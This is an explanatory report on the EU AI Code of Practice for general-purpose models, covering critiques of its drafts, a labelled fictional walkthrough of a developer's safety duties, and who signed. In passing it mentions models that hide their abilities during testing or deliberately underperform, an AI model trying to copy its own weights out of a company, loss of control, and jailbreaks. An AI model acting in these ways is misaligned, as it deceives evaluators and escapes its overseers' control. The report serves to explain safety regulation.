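Critics disagreed about whether companies should have to define an unacceptable level of risk. Under the second draft, a company had to state this level for each risk, if possible on a scale that allowed comparison between companies. CDT praised the third draft for keeping an unacceptable level, which it saw as a red line, and regretted only that the requirement did not extend to risks to rights. ALLAI opposed the idea because it feared that companies would act only when a model was about to reach that level, and that everything below it would come to seem tolerable.

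The final text requires companies to define levels of risk but no longer requires them to label one unacceptable. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached, and the company must justify why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. ALLAI welcomed the removal of the unacceptable level but remains "critically concerned" that commercial companies decide what society should tolerate.

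CDT had the stronger argument. A company that has named an unacceptable level of risk in advance will find it awkward to release a model that reaches that level. If it hasn't named one, it can revise its levels as its models improve, provided it records the reasons. Someone else could have set the limits, but neither the Act nor the AI Office had done so. The second draft allowed for AI Office guidance on unacceptable risk, and the final code still includes an instruction for signatories to read it together with any such guidance.

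### Authors and publishers

Rightsholders' organisations had a narrower aim than the other campaigners. According to Caroli, they wanted disclosure rules strong enough to let them enforce their copyright. The second draft had eleven copyright measures, and companies would have told the authorities how they obtained the rights to their training data. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reported that on 17 February Benifei still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of that data.

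The third draft had six copyright measures. ActuIA's *Code of good practices for general purpose AI*, a report on a French AI news site, found that the draft kept the earlier principles in a milder tone and let signatories refuse to pursue complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The duty to look into datasets obtained from others, which the final code dropped, was already weaker in the third draft. In December, companies were to make reasonable efforts to assess whether such datasets complied with copyright, but under the third draft they only had to try to find out about protected works in them. Developers often train on data that someone else has scraped from the web, and the code's rules on crawling do not govern how that scraping was done.

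Copyright law still applies to those collections, and a voluntary code could not have changed it. Many authors most wanted a way to find out whether a company had used their books, but the chairs could not give them one. That depends on the public summary of training content, for which the AI Office wrote its own template. Early in 2025, Caroli had complained that the second draft did not cover how detailed the summary should be, although the code was supposed to under the Act.

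### How the final text answers each objection

| Objection | Outcome | Clause in the final code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to fundamental rights and democracy became optional | Partly met | Appendix 1.1 makes signatories look for them; Appendix 1.2.1 keeps only risks "specific to high-impact capabilities" |
| Illegal discrimination left the compulsory list | Not met | Appendix 1.4 names four risks, and discrimination is not among them |
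| Outside evaluation should be the rule | Partly met | Appendix 3.5 requires it, except for "similarly safe or safer" models or after a failed search |
| Outside experts see only the risks a company has identified | Not met | Appendix 3.5 ties each evaluation to a risk that the company has identified |
| Key performance indicators disappeared | Not met | No measure contains any, though Measure 3.5 limits delays to outside experts' findings |
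| Publication became the exception | Not met | Measure 10.2 applies "if and insofar as necessary" and asks for summaries |
| Companies decide which risks are acceptable | Not met | Measure 4.1 has each signatory define and justify its own criteria |
| Checks on datasets from third parties became weaker | Not met | None of the copyright chapter's five measures requires them |

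## What must a developer who signs the safety chapter do?

The safety chapter contains ten commitments, which apply from before a model's training until well after its release. The following example shows how they work together. Its company, models and test results are fictional, but the duties come from the text of the chapter, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it. Alder, a company that has signed the chapter, plans a language model called Larch. Training will begin in March 2027, and Alder wants to offer the model in the EU from Monday, 4 October 2027. Alder's earlier model, Rowan, stayed just below the compute threshold, so Larch is its first model with systemic risk.

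### Before training

Alder's first duty, notifying the Commission, comes from the Act itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, in the copy hosted by PPC Land, a provider should estimate a model's training compute before it starts the large pre-training run, the main round of training that builds general capabilities. On 1 February 2027, Alder's engineers estimate 6.0 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold, so the notification is due two weeks later, by 15 February. It should include the estimate to two significant figures and an explanation of the method. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, according to its *Article 52* page, so outsiders should eventually learn that Larch is on it.

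Under Commitment 1, Alder must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The Framework is confirmed once everyone whose approval Alder's own rules require has approved it. Alder notified the Commission on 15 February, so it must confirm the Framework by 15 March. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. The two-week limit matters more for a model that unexpectedly crosses the threshold shortly before release.

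The Framework has to cover:

- the trigger points at which Alder will run quick checks on a model in training;
- the risk tiers, which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, and how Alder uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable;
- the safeguards that each tier calls for;
- forecasts of when Alder will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders can influence the decision to proceed;
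- who is responsible for which part of the work, and how Alder will update the document.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for such a document. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote it for an imaginary developer and cautions that it may not fully comply with the code. Its sample trigger points include every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), the end of each post-training phase, and any point at which a developer is about to give a model new tools or open it to more teams. Alder adopts these. It can automate the checks, which need not meet the chapter's standards for full evaluations, but it must investigate further if a result is worrying.

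The purpose of the forecasts is to have safeguards ready before a model needs them. They may be time ranges or probability distributions, as long as the company explains its assumptions. METR's template leaves blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Alder estimates a 10% chance of reaching its second tier for cyberattacks by July 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of 2028.

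Under Commitment 8, Alder must also assign responsibility for these risks. The chapter describes one arrangement that is sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them but must not be in charge of research or products. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, tells the board whether risk management is working. Alder can organise itself differently, but either way its board must ensure that whoever is given these responsibilities has adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

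The last part of Commitment 8, on a "healthy risk culture", is much looser. It only lists examples of what such a culture might include, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy. The promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers is also only an example, though EU whistleblower law applies to Alder in any case.

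### The risks Alder has to study

These duties apply before the company releases Larch. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and Commitment 4 lets a signatory continue developing a model only while its risks are acceptable. It is less clear whether the duties cover a model that is never released. Henry Papadatos, who commented on the drafts, writes in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that models used only for a company's own AI research fall outside the code. He calls this a crucial gap because such models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk. Andrš disputes that reading of the Act. The chapter's wording slightly supports Andrš, since the Framework must take account of models that a company develops or uses as well as those it sells, but a voluntary text can't extend the law.

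Commitment 2 is to identify the risks. Alder always has to assess four of them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where the model makes it significantly easier to carry out an attack or makes the attack significantly worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, where the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure;
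- harmful manipulation, where the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Alder cannot argue that any of the four risks is irrelevant to Larch. It can argue this only about the other risks it must search for, such as those to fundamental rights. In this search, Alder considers what Larch can do, how Larch tends to behave (for example, whether it deceives people) and the conditions of its use, such as its tools and number of users.

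For each risk that remains, Alder writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. METR's examples include a computer worm built from several elite-level exploits, a model that guides a beginner in biology step by step to a dangerous pathogen, and a model that hides its abilities during testing. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate".

Commitment 3 is to analyse each risk. Alder collects information that does not depend on Larch, for instance from scientific papers, incident databases and interviews with experts. It then tests the model, works out how it could cause harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

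The rules for the tests, in an appendix, are among the most detailed in the chapter and are meant to prevent a company from underestimating its model. Testers must get at least as much out of Larch as the people likely to misuse it could, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately performs badly. Where appropriate, they get a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. METR suggests letting an AI agent work on a task until its performance levels off or it has cost as much as a skilled human would. Testers need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years of work in the field, and enough time. The text gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

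The tests must be "at least state-of-the-art", a phrase that recurs throughout the chapter. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, and places it above best practice, which is what providers themselves accept as best. Alder therefore can't defend a weak method by pointing out that its competitors use it. It may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. The standard rises as the science improves, with no need to rewrite the code. The standard gives less guidance on subjects such as manipulation, for which METR's template does not propose a tier.

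Papadatos considers the estimate of probability and severity a major advance because companies typically only compare test scores with capability thresholds. The text is less demanding than this suggests. Alder could give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, but it could also just give a single word such as "moderate". The AI Office could still object to a single word if better methods of estimation existed.

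### From test result to decision

Under Commitment 4, Alder compares what it has found with the criteria in its Framework. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must be measurable tiers defined by capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, Alder can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

METR's sample tier for cyber offence is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Alder builds on this measure:

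| Tier | Length of hacking task the model completes half the time | Safeguards before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 expert hours | Training to refuse harmful requests, and monitoring of users |
| 2 | 40 expert hours | Also identity checks for advanced cyber functions, and filters that stop all but 2% of skilled attempts to get past them |
| 3 | 160 expert hours | Access for vetted security organisations only |

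In early September 2027, Alder's own testers find that Larch completes 18-hour tasks half the time. Outside evaluators with better tools find that it does the same for 24-hour tasks, and Alder uses the higher figure. On that result alone, Larch is in tier 1.

Alder must then add a safety margin. The text requires this margin to take account of changes in the model after the test, weaknesses in the test itself, and the chance that safeguards will fail. Alder remembers that Rowan's users got it to complete tasks 1.5 times as long as the company's tests had suggested. It also expects updates to lengthen Larch's tasks by a quarter before the next full assessment:

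24 hours × 1.5 × 1.25 = 45 hours

That is above 40, so Alder treats Larch as a tier 2 model. Tier 3 remains out of reach.

Hired experts next make 500 attempts to get past the filters and succeed 10 times, or 2%, which just meets the limit. Alder doubles the figure to allow for techniques that nobody has found yet, and the resulting 4% exceeds the limit, so the risk is not acceptable. Without the margins, Alder would have put Larch in tier 1 and released it.

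The chapter bars Alder from going ahead until the risk is acceptable. Alder has to keep Larch off the market or restrict access to it, improve the safeguards, and repeat the identification, analysis and decision. A company whose model was already on sale might have to withdraw or recall it. Alder retrains its filters and tests them with another 500 attempts, of which 4 succeed. Doubling that 0.8% rate gives 1.6%, so Larch passes.

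The company still has to go through the other risks in the same way and judge the overall risk. METR notes that the code prescribes no method for this, and mentions one proposal from elsewhere, a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The outcome depended heavily on the margin. If Alder had multiplied by 1.2 instead of 1.5 to allow for weaknesses in its tests, the result would have been 36 hours. Larch would have stayed in tier 1, and Alder could have released it after the first round. The text requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size.

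### Safeguards against misuse and theft

Under Commitment 5, the safeguards on the model's behaviour must withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) and fine-tuning that removes its refusals. The text lists eight kinds of safeguard, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data and opening access in stages, but none is compulsory. A company that lets anyone download its model's weights will need different protections from one that keeps them on its own servers, because it can't monitor users or update a filter on someone else's computer.

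Commitment 6, on security, is more exact and requires Alder to set a Security Goal that names the attackers its defences must stop. These always include insiders, and in this chapter an insider can be an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. They also include outside groups that don't work for a state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Alder has to include state hackers only if it expects them to attack, though a company with one of the world's most advanced models would find it hard to justify not expecting them.

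An appendix lists the measures. Alder keeps a register of every place where it stores the model's weights, encrypts the weights, carries out background checks on staff who could reach them, and reviews at least every six months which people and programs have access. It can replace a listed measure if its alternative achieves the same objective. It can also strengthen the protection in stages as the model's capabilities grow.

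A thief can steal a model before its release, so METR's template calls for strong protection before a company develops a model that reaches the template's cyber tier. The template uses SL3, a security level from the research organisation RAND that should stop most malicious attackers. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from it. The commitment ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

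### Outside evaluators and the Model Report

Larch needed outside evaluators for every systemic risk because neither of the chapter's two exceptions applied. It was more capable than Rowan, and Alder's search found qualified evaluators. The public call takes 20 business days and the tests take another 20, or eight weeks in total, so Alder opened its call in June to leave time for a second round.

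Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and their own security procedures, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. To count as independent, they must not depend on Alder for money, operations or management, and Alder must not control their conclusions. This does not rule out payment, but a testing firm that relied on Alder's fees to stay in business would presumably not qualify. Alder must give evaluators adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test questions and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass the next test.

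The findings go into the Model Report, the subject of Commitment 7. In it, Alder explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that would no longer be true. The report also contains:

- a description of the model, the principles it should follow and its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each;
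- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- the outside evaluators' reports, where confidentiality allows, or the reason there are none;
- an outline of how Alder intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples are a useful check because a company can't choose its most reassuring transcripts, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. Smaller companies may provide less detail.

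Alder must give the AI Office the report by the time Larch goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. If the AI Office considers Alder to be acting in good faith, Alder can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, which for a release on 4 October means 25 October. In that case, Alder must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any news that changes the wider picture of systemic risk, such as a much more efficient way to train models. The chapter does not require Alder to wait for the AI Office's approval before the release, so a regulator who disagreed with Alder's safety margin might read about it only on the day the public got access.

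### The year after release

Alder must keep monitoring Larch once people are using it. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and searches of known malware for signs that the model was involved. Alder must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also publish its criteria for choosing these evaluators, and it may not take legal or technical action against them for their findings if they follow the rules.

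In January 2028, Alder decides to let Larch operate a computer by itself. Under the guidelines, Larch remains the same model, because later development by the same provider does not create a new one. But its capabilities have changed materially, so Alder must complete a new full assessment and update the Model Report before customers get the new function. Larch is also among Alder's most capable models, so Alder must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with the next due by July. There are exceptions, such as when nothing about the model has changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

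In February, Alder finishes Aspen, a smaller model that it trained separately but that is also above the compute threshold. Aspen can take a lighter path if it is similarly safe or safer than Larch. Larch can serve as the reference because it has been through the full process, Alder knows it well, and nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The comparison has three conditions:

- Alder foresees no materially different way in which Aspen could cause the harm;
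- Aspen scores no higher than Larch on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk;
- Alder knows of no other difference, for example in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

Alder makes this comparison separately for each risk. Where Aspen passes, it needs no outside evaluators before or after release. If Aspen passes for every risk, Alder can also skip the six-monthly updates. If Larch later turns out to be unsuitable as a reference, Alder has six months to find another one or do everything it skipped.

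A model can also serve as a reference if it was on the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025, even though it never went through the process. The other conditions still apply, so a company can't rely on an old model it has reason to think is dangerous. This concession matters less as new models outperform those of 2025. The code is less clear about whether a model that took the lighter path can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in risk could add up.

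On 10 May 2028, Alder learns that criminals used Larch to break into the computers of a water company. Commitment 9 sets a deadline for the first report on a serious incident, which depends on the type of harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
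| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The water supply was never interrupted, so the incident is a cybersecurity breach and the report is due by 15 May. The deadline runs from when Alder becomes aware of Larch's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report. The deadlines seem to depend more on how fast harm can spread than on how grave it is, since a company has five times as long to report a death as a power grid failure.

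The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what Alder is doing about it. Alder then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies can use a template that the Commission published on 4 November 2025, which follows Commitment 9 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

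If the incident means that Alder's reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, Alder must also update the Model Report. By 4 October 2028, a year after release, Alder must assess whether its Framework will still be adequate over the next 12 months. It must also record any occasion on which it broke its own rules, and explain why.

Commitment 10 covers the remaining paperwork. Alder keeps detailed descriptions of Larch, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and records its key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them. It also publishes summaries of the Framework and the Model Report if systemic risk makes this necessary. Papadatos counts these summaries among the chapter's advances and presents them as an unconditional duty. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses the condition and concludes that it significantly reduces public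 scrutiny. CSET's reading is closer to the text, so people outside the AI Office might never learn that Alder's first round of tests had failed.

### Who decides what is safe enough

Most of the numbers in the chapter are deadlines, storage periods or minimum amounts of testing, and it sets none for the acceptable level of risk. Alder chose its own 40-hour tier, 2% limit and safety margins, and also judged whether Larch met them. METR's template calls for identity checks from eight hours upwards. Alder starts them at 40, which the chapter allows if the company can justify it.

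Papadatos contrasts this freedom with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. He wants AI regulators to work towards similar limits but concedes that they are hard to define for every risk while the field is young. The concession is reasonable, because aircraft regulators can check their limit against decades of accident records and nobody has comparable data on pandemics engineered with the help of AI.

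CSET also replies that although companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, they have to choose it in advance, so they can't adjust it when a release is near. This is only partly right, because companies can still revise those levels. After Larch failed in September, Alder could have raised its second tier from 40 to 50 hours and gone ahead. It would have had to send the AI Office the new version and explain why the limit it had justified in March was wrong, which would have made it hard to change the limit quietly.

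A Framework can even include an exception from the start, called a marginal-risk clause, for when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model and the company considers pressing ahead in response. The Signatory Taskforce, a forum of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Commitment 4 does not mention competitors. A company that relied on such a clause would have to argue that a risk becomes more acceptable because someone else is already taking it.

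## Who signed, who refused, and what does signing change?

Twenty-six companies had signed the whole code by 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had announced that it would not sign. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, and xAI was still signed up to the safety chapter alone.

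### The list and its changes

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Listed in August 2025 and still listed in September 2026 (18) | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer |
| Listed in August 2025 but since gone (8) | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing |
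| Joined later (3) | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, AI Studio Delta |
| Safety chapter only | xAI |

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 names, including all eight that later disappeared (Re-AuditIA apparently under the new name re-inventa). By 1 August the list was down to 21. The eight left in the last months before the Commission could enforce the rules, but it has not said why. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed firms that did not develop general-purpose models. The second explanation does not fit perfectly, because the Commission also lets "potential future" providers sign. A company missing from the list may still have signed, since the Commission publishes signatures only with the signatory's agreement.

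None of the eight was a leading model developer. All the large developers on the first list were still listed in September 2026, a month after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

### What the companies said

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to signing, and OpenAI became the second on 11 July 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice citing legal uncertainty* reported that Mistral had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. These positions are compatible because a company that fails to get a law postponed may still want the easiest way to comply with it.

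OpenAI promised to sign the code if the AI Board approved the text as it stood. Its statement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, is mostly about business. The company announced a European expansion, including bids to help build the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) and partnerships with governments, and complained that regulation had too often been the focus. It said the code reinforced measures it already had, such as its Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI still endorsed the code a year later in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026).

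Anthropic was the most supportive of the large signatories. It wrote that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that the required Frameworks would build on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It mainly asked for flexibility. The company had revised that policy several times as it learned from using it, and it pointed out that the industry was still working out how to assess the risks the code lists.

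Google announced on 30 July that it would sign, two days before the Commission published the list of signatories. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* granted that the final text was better than the early drafts but listed three worries: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets is only partly justified, since signatories can keep them out of what they publish. However, the required tests can delay a release.

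Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was less definite. "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents," he said on 18 July, according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). He added that Microsoft wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. He leaned towards signing before reading the text, which suggests that good relations with the regulator mattered at least as much as the details.

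xAI divided the code in two. Its statement of 31 July, quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), conceded that a portion of the Act and the code promotes safety. It called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". The company thus accepted 32 of the code's 40 measures, including by far the most demanding ones, and rejected the two short chapters. This got it less than the statement implies. xAI was objecting to the Act as well as the code, and the Act's own copyright and transparency duties still bind it.

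On 18 July, Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports his two objections, that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that it contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan did not name any of these measures. His full post, reprinted by the law firm UGGC Avocats, also cites more than 40 large European businesses that had asked the Commission to pause the Act's implementation.

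Meta objects to the general-purpose AI code, but it has signed a separate code under the Act on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission (2026) lists Meta among that code's 266 signatories, as of its 18 November update.

No Chinese developer was on the first list, as TechInformed noted at the time, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were still absent in September 2026. The Act still applies to any model they place on the EU market. One possible reason for their absence is that Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, and the code is less useful to a developer whose model qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption.

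### Does the code go beyond the Act?

A voluntary code can't add to anyone's legal duties, so in one sense Kaplan's claim cannot be right. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, quotes a description of the code as guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens".

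But a company deciding whether to sign wants to know what it would be promising beyond the words of the law. Setting the two texts side by side gives a better test:

| Subject | Required by Articles 53 and 55 of the Act | Added by the code |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Outside evaluators by default before release, and free access for others afterwards |
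| Managing risk | Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | A written Framework, measurable risk tiers and oversight by the board |
| Incidents | Reporting serious incidents | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for the first report |
| Security | Adequate cybersecurity | A minimum set of attackers to defend against, and a list of measures |
| Copyright | A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Five measures, including steps against infringing output and a channel for complaints |
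| Publication | A summary of training content | Summaries of the Framework and Model Report where systemic risk makes them necessary |

Most of the additions spell out how to do something the Act already requires. A duty to report incidents needs some deadline, and a company can hardly assess risks without a method, so the claim that the additions go "far beyond the scope" of the Act is wrong on these subjects.

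Kaplan has a better case on three other measures. The rule on outside evaluators narrows the choice of testers that the Act's preamble seems to leave open. The code also calls for public summaries of safety documents, which the two articles do not require. Under the copyright chapter, as LexBlog quotes it, rightsholders can complain about "the non-compliance of Signatories with their commitments pursuant to this Chapter", so a complaint can concern a broken commitment as well as a broken law. All three measures still serve an aim of the Act, and they make the code somewhat stricter than the law's wording, but by much less than Kaplan claimed.

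His other complaint, about uncertainty, has some support from lawyers. Latham & Watkins warned that the code's instructions on compliance and audit structures may clash with the way companies already divide responsibility, and that the code leaves some questions open, such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents. But refusing to sign does little to reduce the uncertainty, because without the code a company has only the Act's few general sentences to go by and has to persuade the Commission that its own interpretation of them is adequate.

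### What a signature changes

By signing, a company tells the Commission that it intends to follow the code. A senior executive or someone else with authority to bind the company signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. There is no deadline, although the Commission asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025. The Commission's main promise to signatories, in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), was that enforcement would focus on whether they adhere to the code, so they know in advance what the AI Office will check.

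The European Commission said in its answers to questions about signing that new signatories would count as acting in good faith even if they had not put every measure in place immediately, for example because new cybersecurity takes time to build. The AI Office would help them catch up. A company that leaves out a chapter, as xAI did with two, loses the benefits of signing for the duties that chapter covers.

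A company that doesn't sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the code. Suppose a developer tests its models only with its own staff. In its gap analysis, the developer would note that the code normally calls for outside evaluators and argue that its internal tests are enough to meet Article 55. Even a company that rejected the code is therefore measured against it, and may have to justify omitting measures that go further than the Act. This is a stronger objection than the one Kaplan made. In Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, lawyers at the firm William Fry also question how voluntary the code is.

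Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. The Commission presents this as a practical matter rather than a punishment, explaining that it knows less about how these companies comply and so has to ask more, including about changes they make to a model after release.

Signing may also affect fines, because the Commission must take commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount (European Commission, *Article 101*). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny. Article 101 does not guarantee a smaller fine, however. A company that kept most of its commitments could ask for leniency, but one that signed and then ignored them would have little basis for asking,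 and the Commission might even count the broken commitments against it.

A less obvious benefit of signing is a place in the Signatory Taskforce. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the taskforce first met on 30 January 2026 and that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined. At the fourth meeting, in July, the AI Office explained how analysing the use of a released model can inform risk assessment and what companies must tell rightsholders about their web crawlers, CADE reported. Members learn how the regulator interprets individual measures and can respond before that interpretation becomes established practice.

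Companies that signed the code still face questions from the AI Office. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code, for further details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This is consistent with the Commission's promise, which was only that non-signatories might get more requests, and any regulator would have asked about such incidents. But a company that has had a serious incident can't expect signing to reduce this scrutiny much.

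A signatory can withdraw at any time, and its signature does not carry over to later versions of the code. The AI Office is to review the text at least every two years and would invite signatories to sign any update, so a company that dislikes a change can decline to sign the new version.

### Why sign, and when does refusal pay?

Because the Act applies whether or not a company signs, signing adds only the burden of measures the company would not otherwise have taken. For OpenAI and Anthropic this burden was probably small, because both say they already had frameworks of the kind the code requires. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) concludes that many companies signed despite their protests to avoid risking non-compliance or harm to their reputation. OpenAI's statement also suggests a commercial motive, since a company that hopes to sell to European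 governments has reason to show that it accepts European rules. The decision was easier because companies could withdraw and the Commission could not fine anyone during the first year.

Refusal makes more sense for a company that finds particular measures expensive, has the lawyers to defend its own approach, and expects the AI Office to treat signatories and non-signatories much the same. It may also hope that the EU will weaken the rules, or that its own government will take its side. Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

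A developer's decision to sign can depend on how closely the AI Office questions non-signatories. Suppose, as an invented example, that following the code would cost a developer €5 million a year more than its own way of complying with the Act. If refusing means spending €2 million a year on the gap analysis and additional requests, refusal saves €3 million, and the developer will sign only if it values goodwill and a lower risk of fines at more than that. If closer questioning raises the cost of refusing to €6 million, signing is cheaper even if goodwill is worth nothing.

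The Commission therefore has to treat signatories and non-signatories noticeably differently. If Meta got the same treatment as Google, Google would gain nothing from its commitments and could withdraw. But the more the AI Office presses companies that refuse to sign, the less voluntary the code becomes, and the more justified the American accusation looks. The Commission says it asks more of companies it knows less about. This explanation offers a way to avoid both problems, because it would justify close questioning of a company whose gap analysis is vague, but not of one that has documented its methods as thoroughly as any signatory.

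## Has the code changed what developers do?

Several large developers had safety policies before work on the code began, so a fair test of the code's effect has to account for what they were already doing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first of these policies to September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. Four more joined later, and twelve companies had published policies by December 2025.

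### Practice before the code

On 11 July 2025, the day after the code came out, Stelling, Yang and colleagues published *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, which compares the code's third draft with existing practice. For each measure under the draft's 16 safety commitments, they looked for matching passages in public documents, such as safety policies and model cards, from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

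So most of the draft had some precedent, which weakens the complaint that the chairs were inventing duties. The result is still modest. If five of more than a dozen companies have written something on a measure, most may have written nothing, and a relevant passage can commit a company to much less than the measure requires. The five could also differ from measure to measure.

Siméon Campos, a co-author of the mapping, thought that practice was patchy in just this way. He runs SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management and rates companies' safety policies. In a talk in August 2025, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), he said that companies had been "cherry picking", with one covering persuasion and another cyberattacks, so that none was ahead of the rest on everything. He also described practices that were rare almost everywhere:

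- Companies tested for risks they had selected in advance and seldom reported any open-ended search for others.
- They hardly ever published the scenarios behind their safeguards. The exception he gave was Meta, which went on to refuse the code.
- They did not reliably document tests before a release. Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, and OpenAI offered o3 inside its deep research tool long before publishing a card for it.
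- None of them published estimates of how likely a given harm was, although he assumed that some made such estimates privately.

### Scores from the first months

SaferAI's researchers also led the most detailed scoring of companies' policies since the code came out. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and supported each of the 780 scores with reasons and quotations. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

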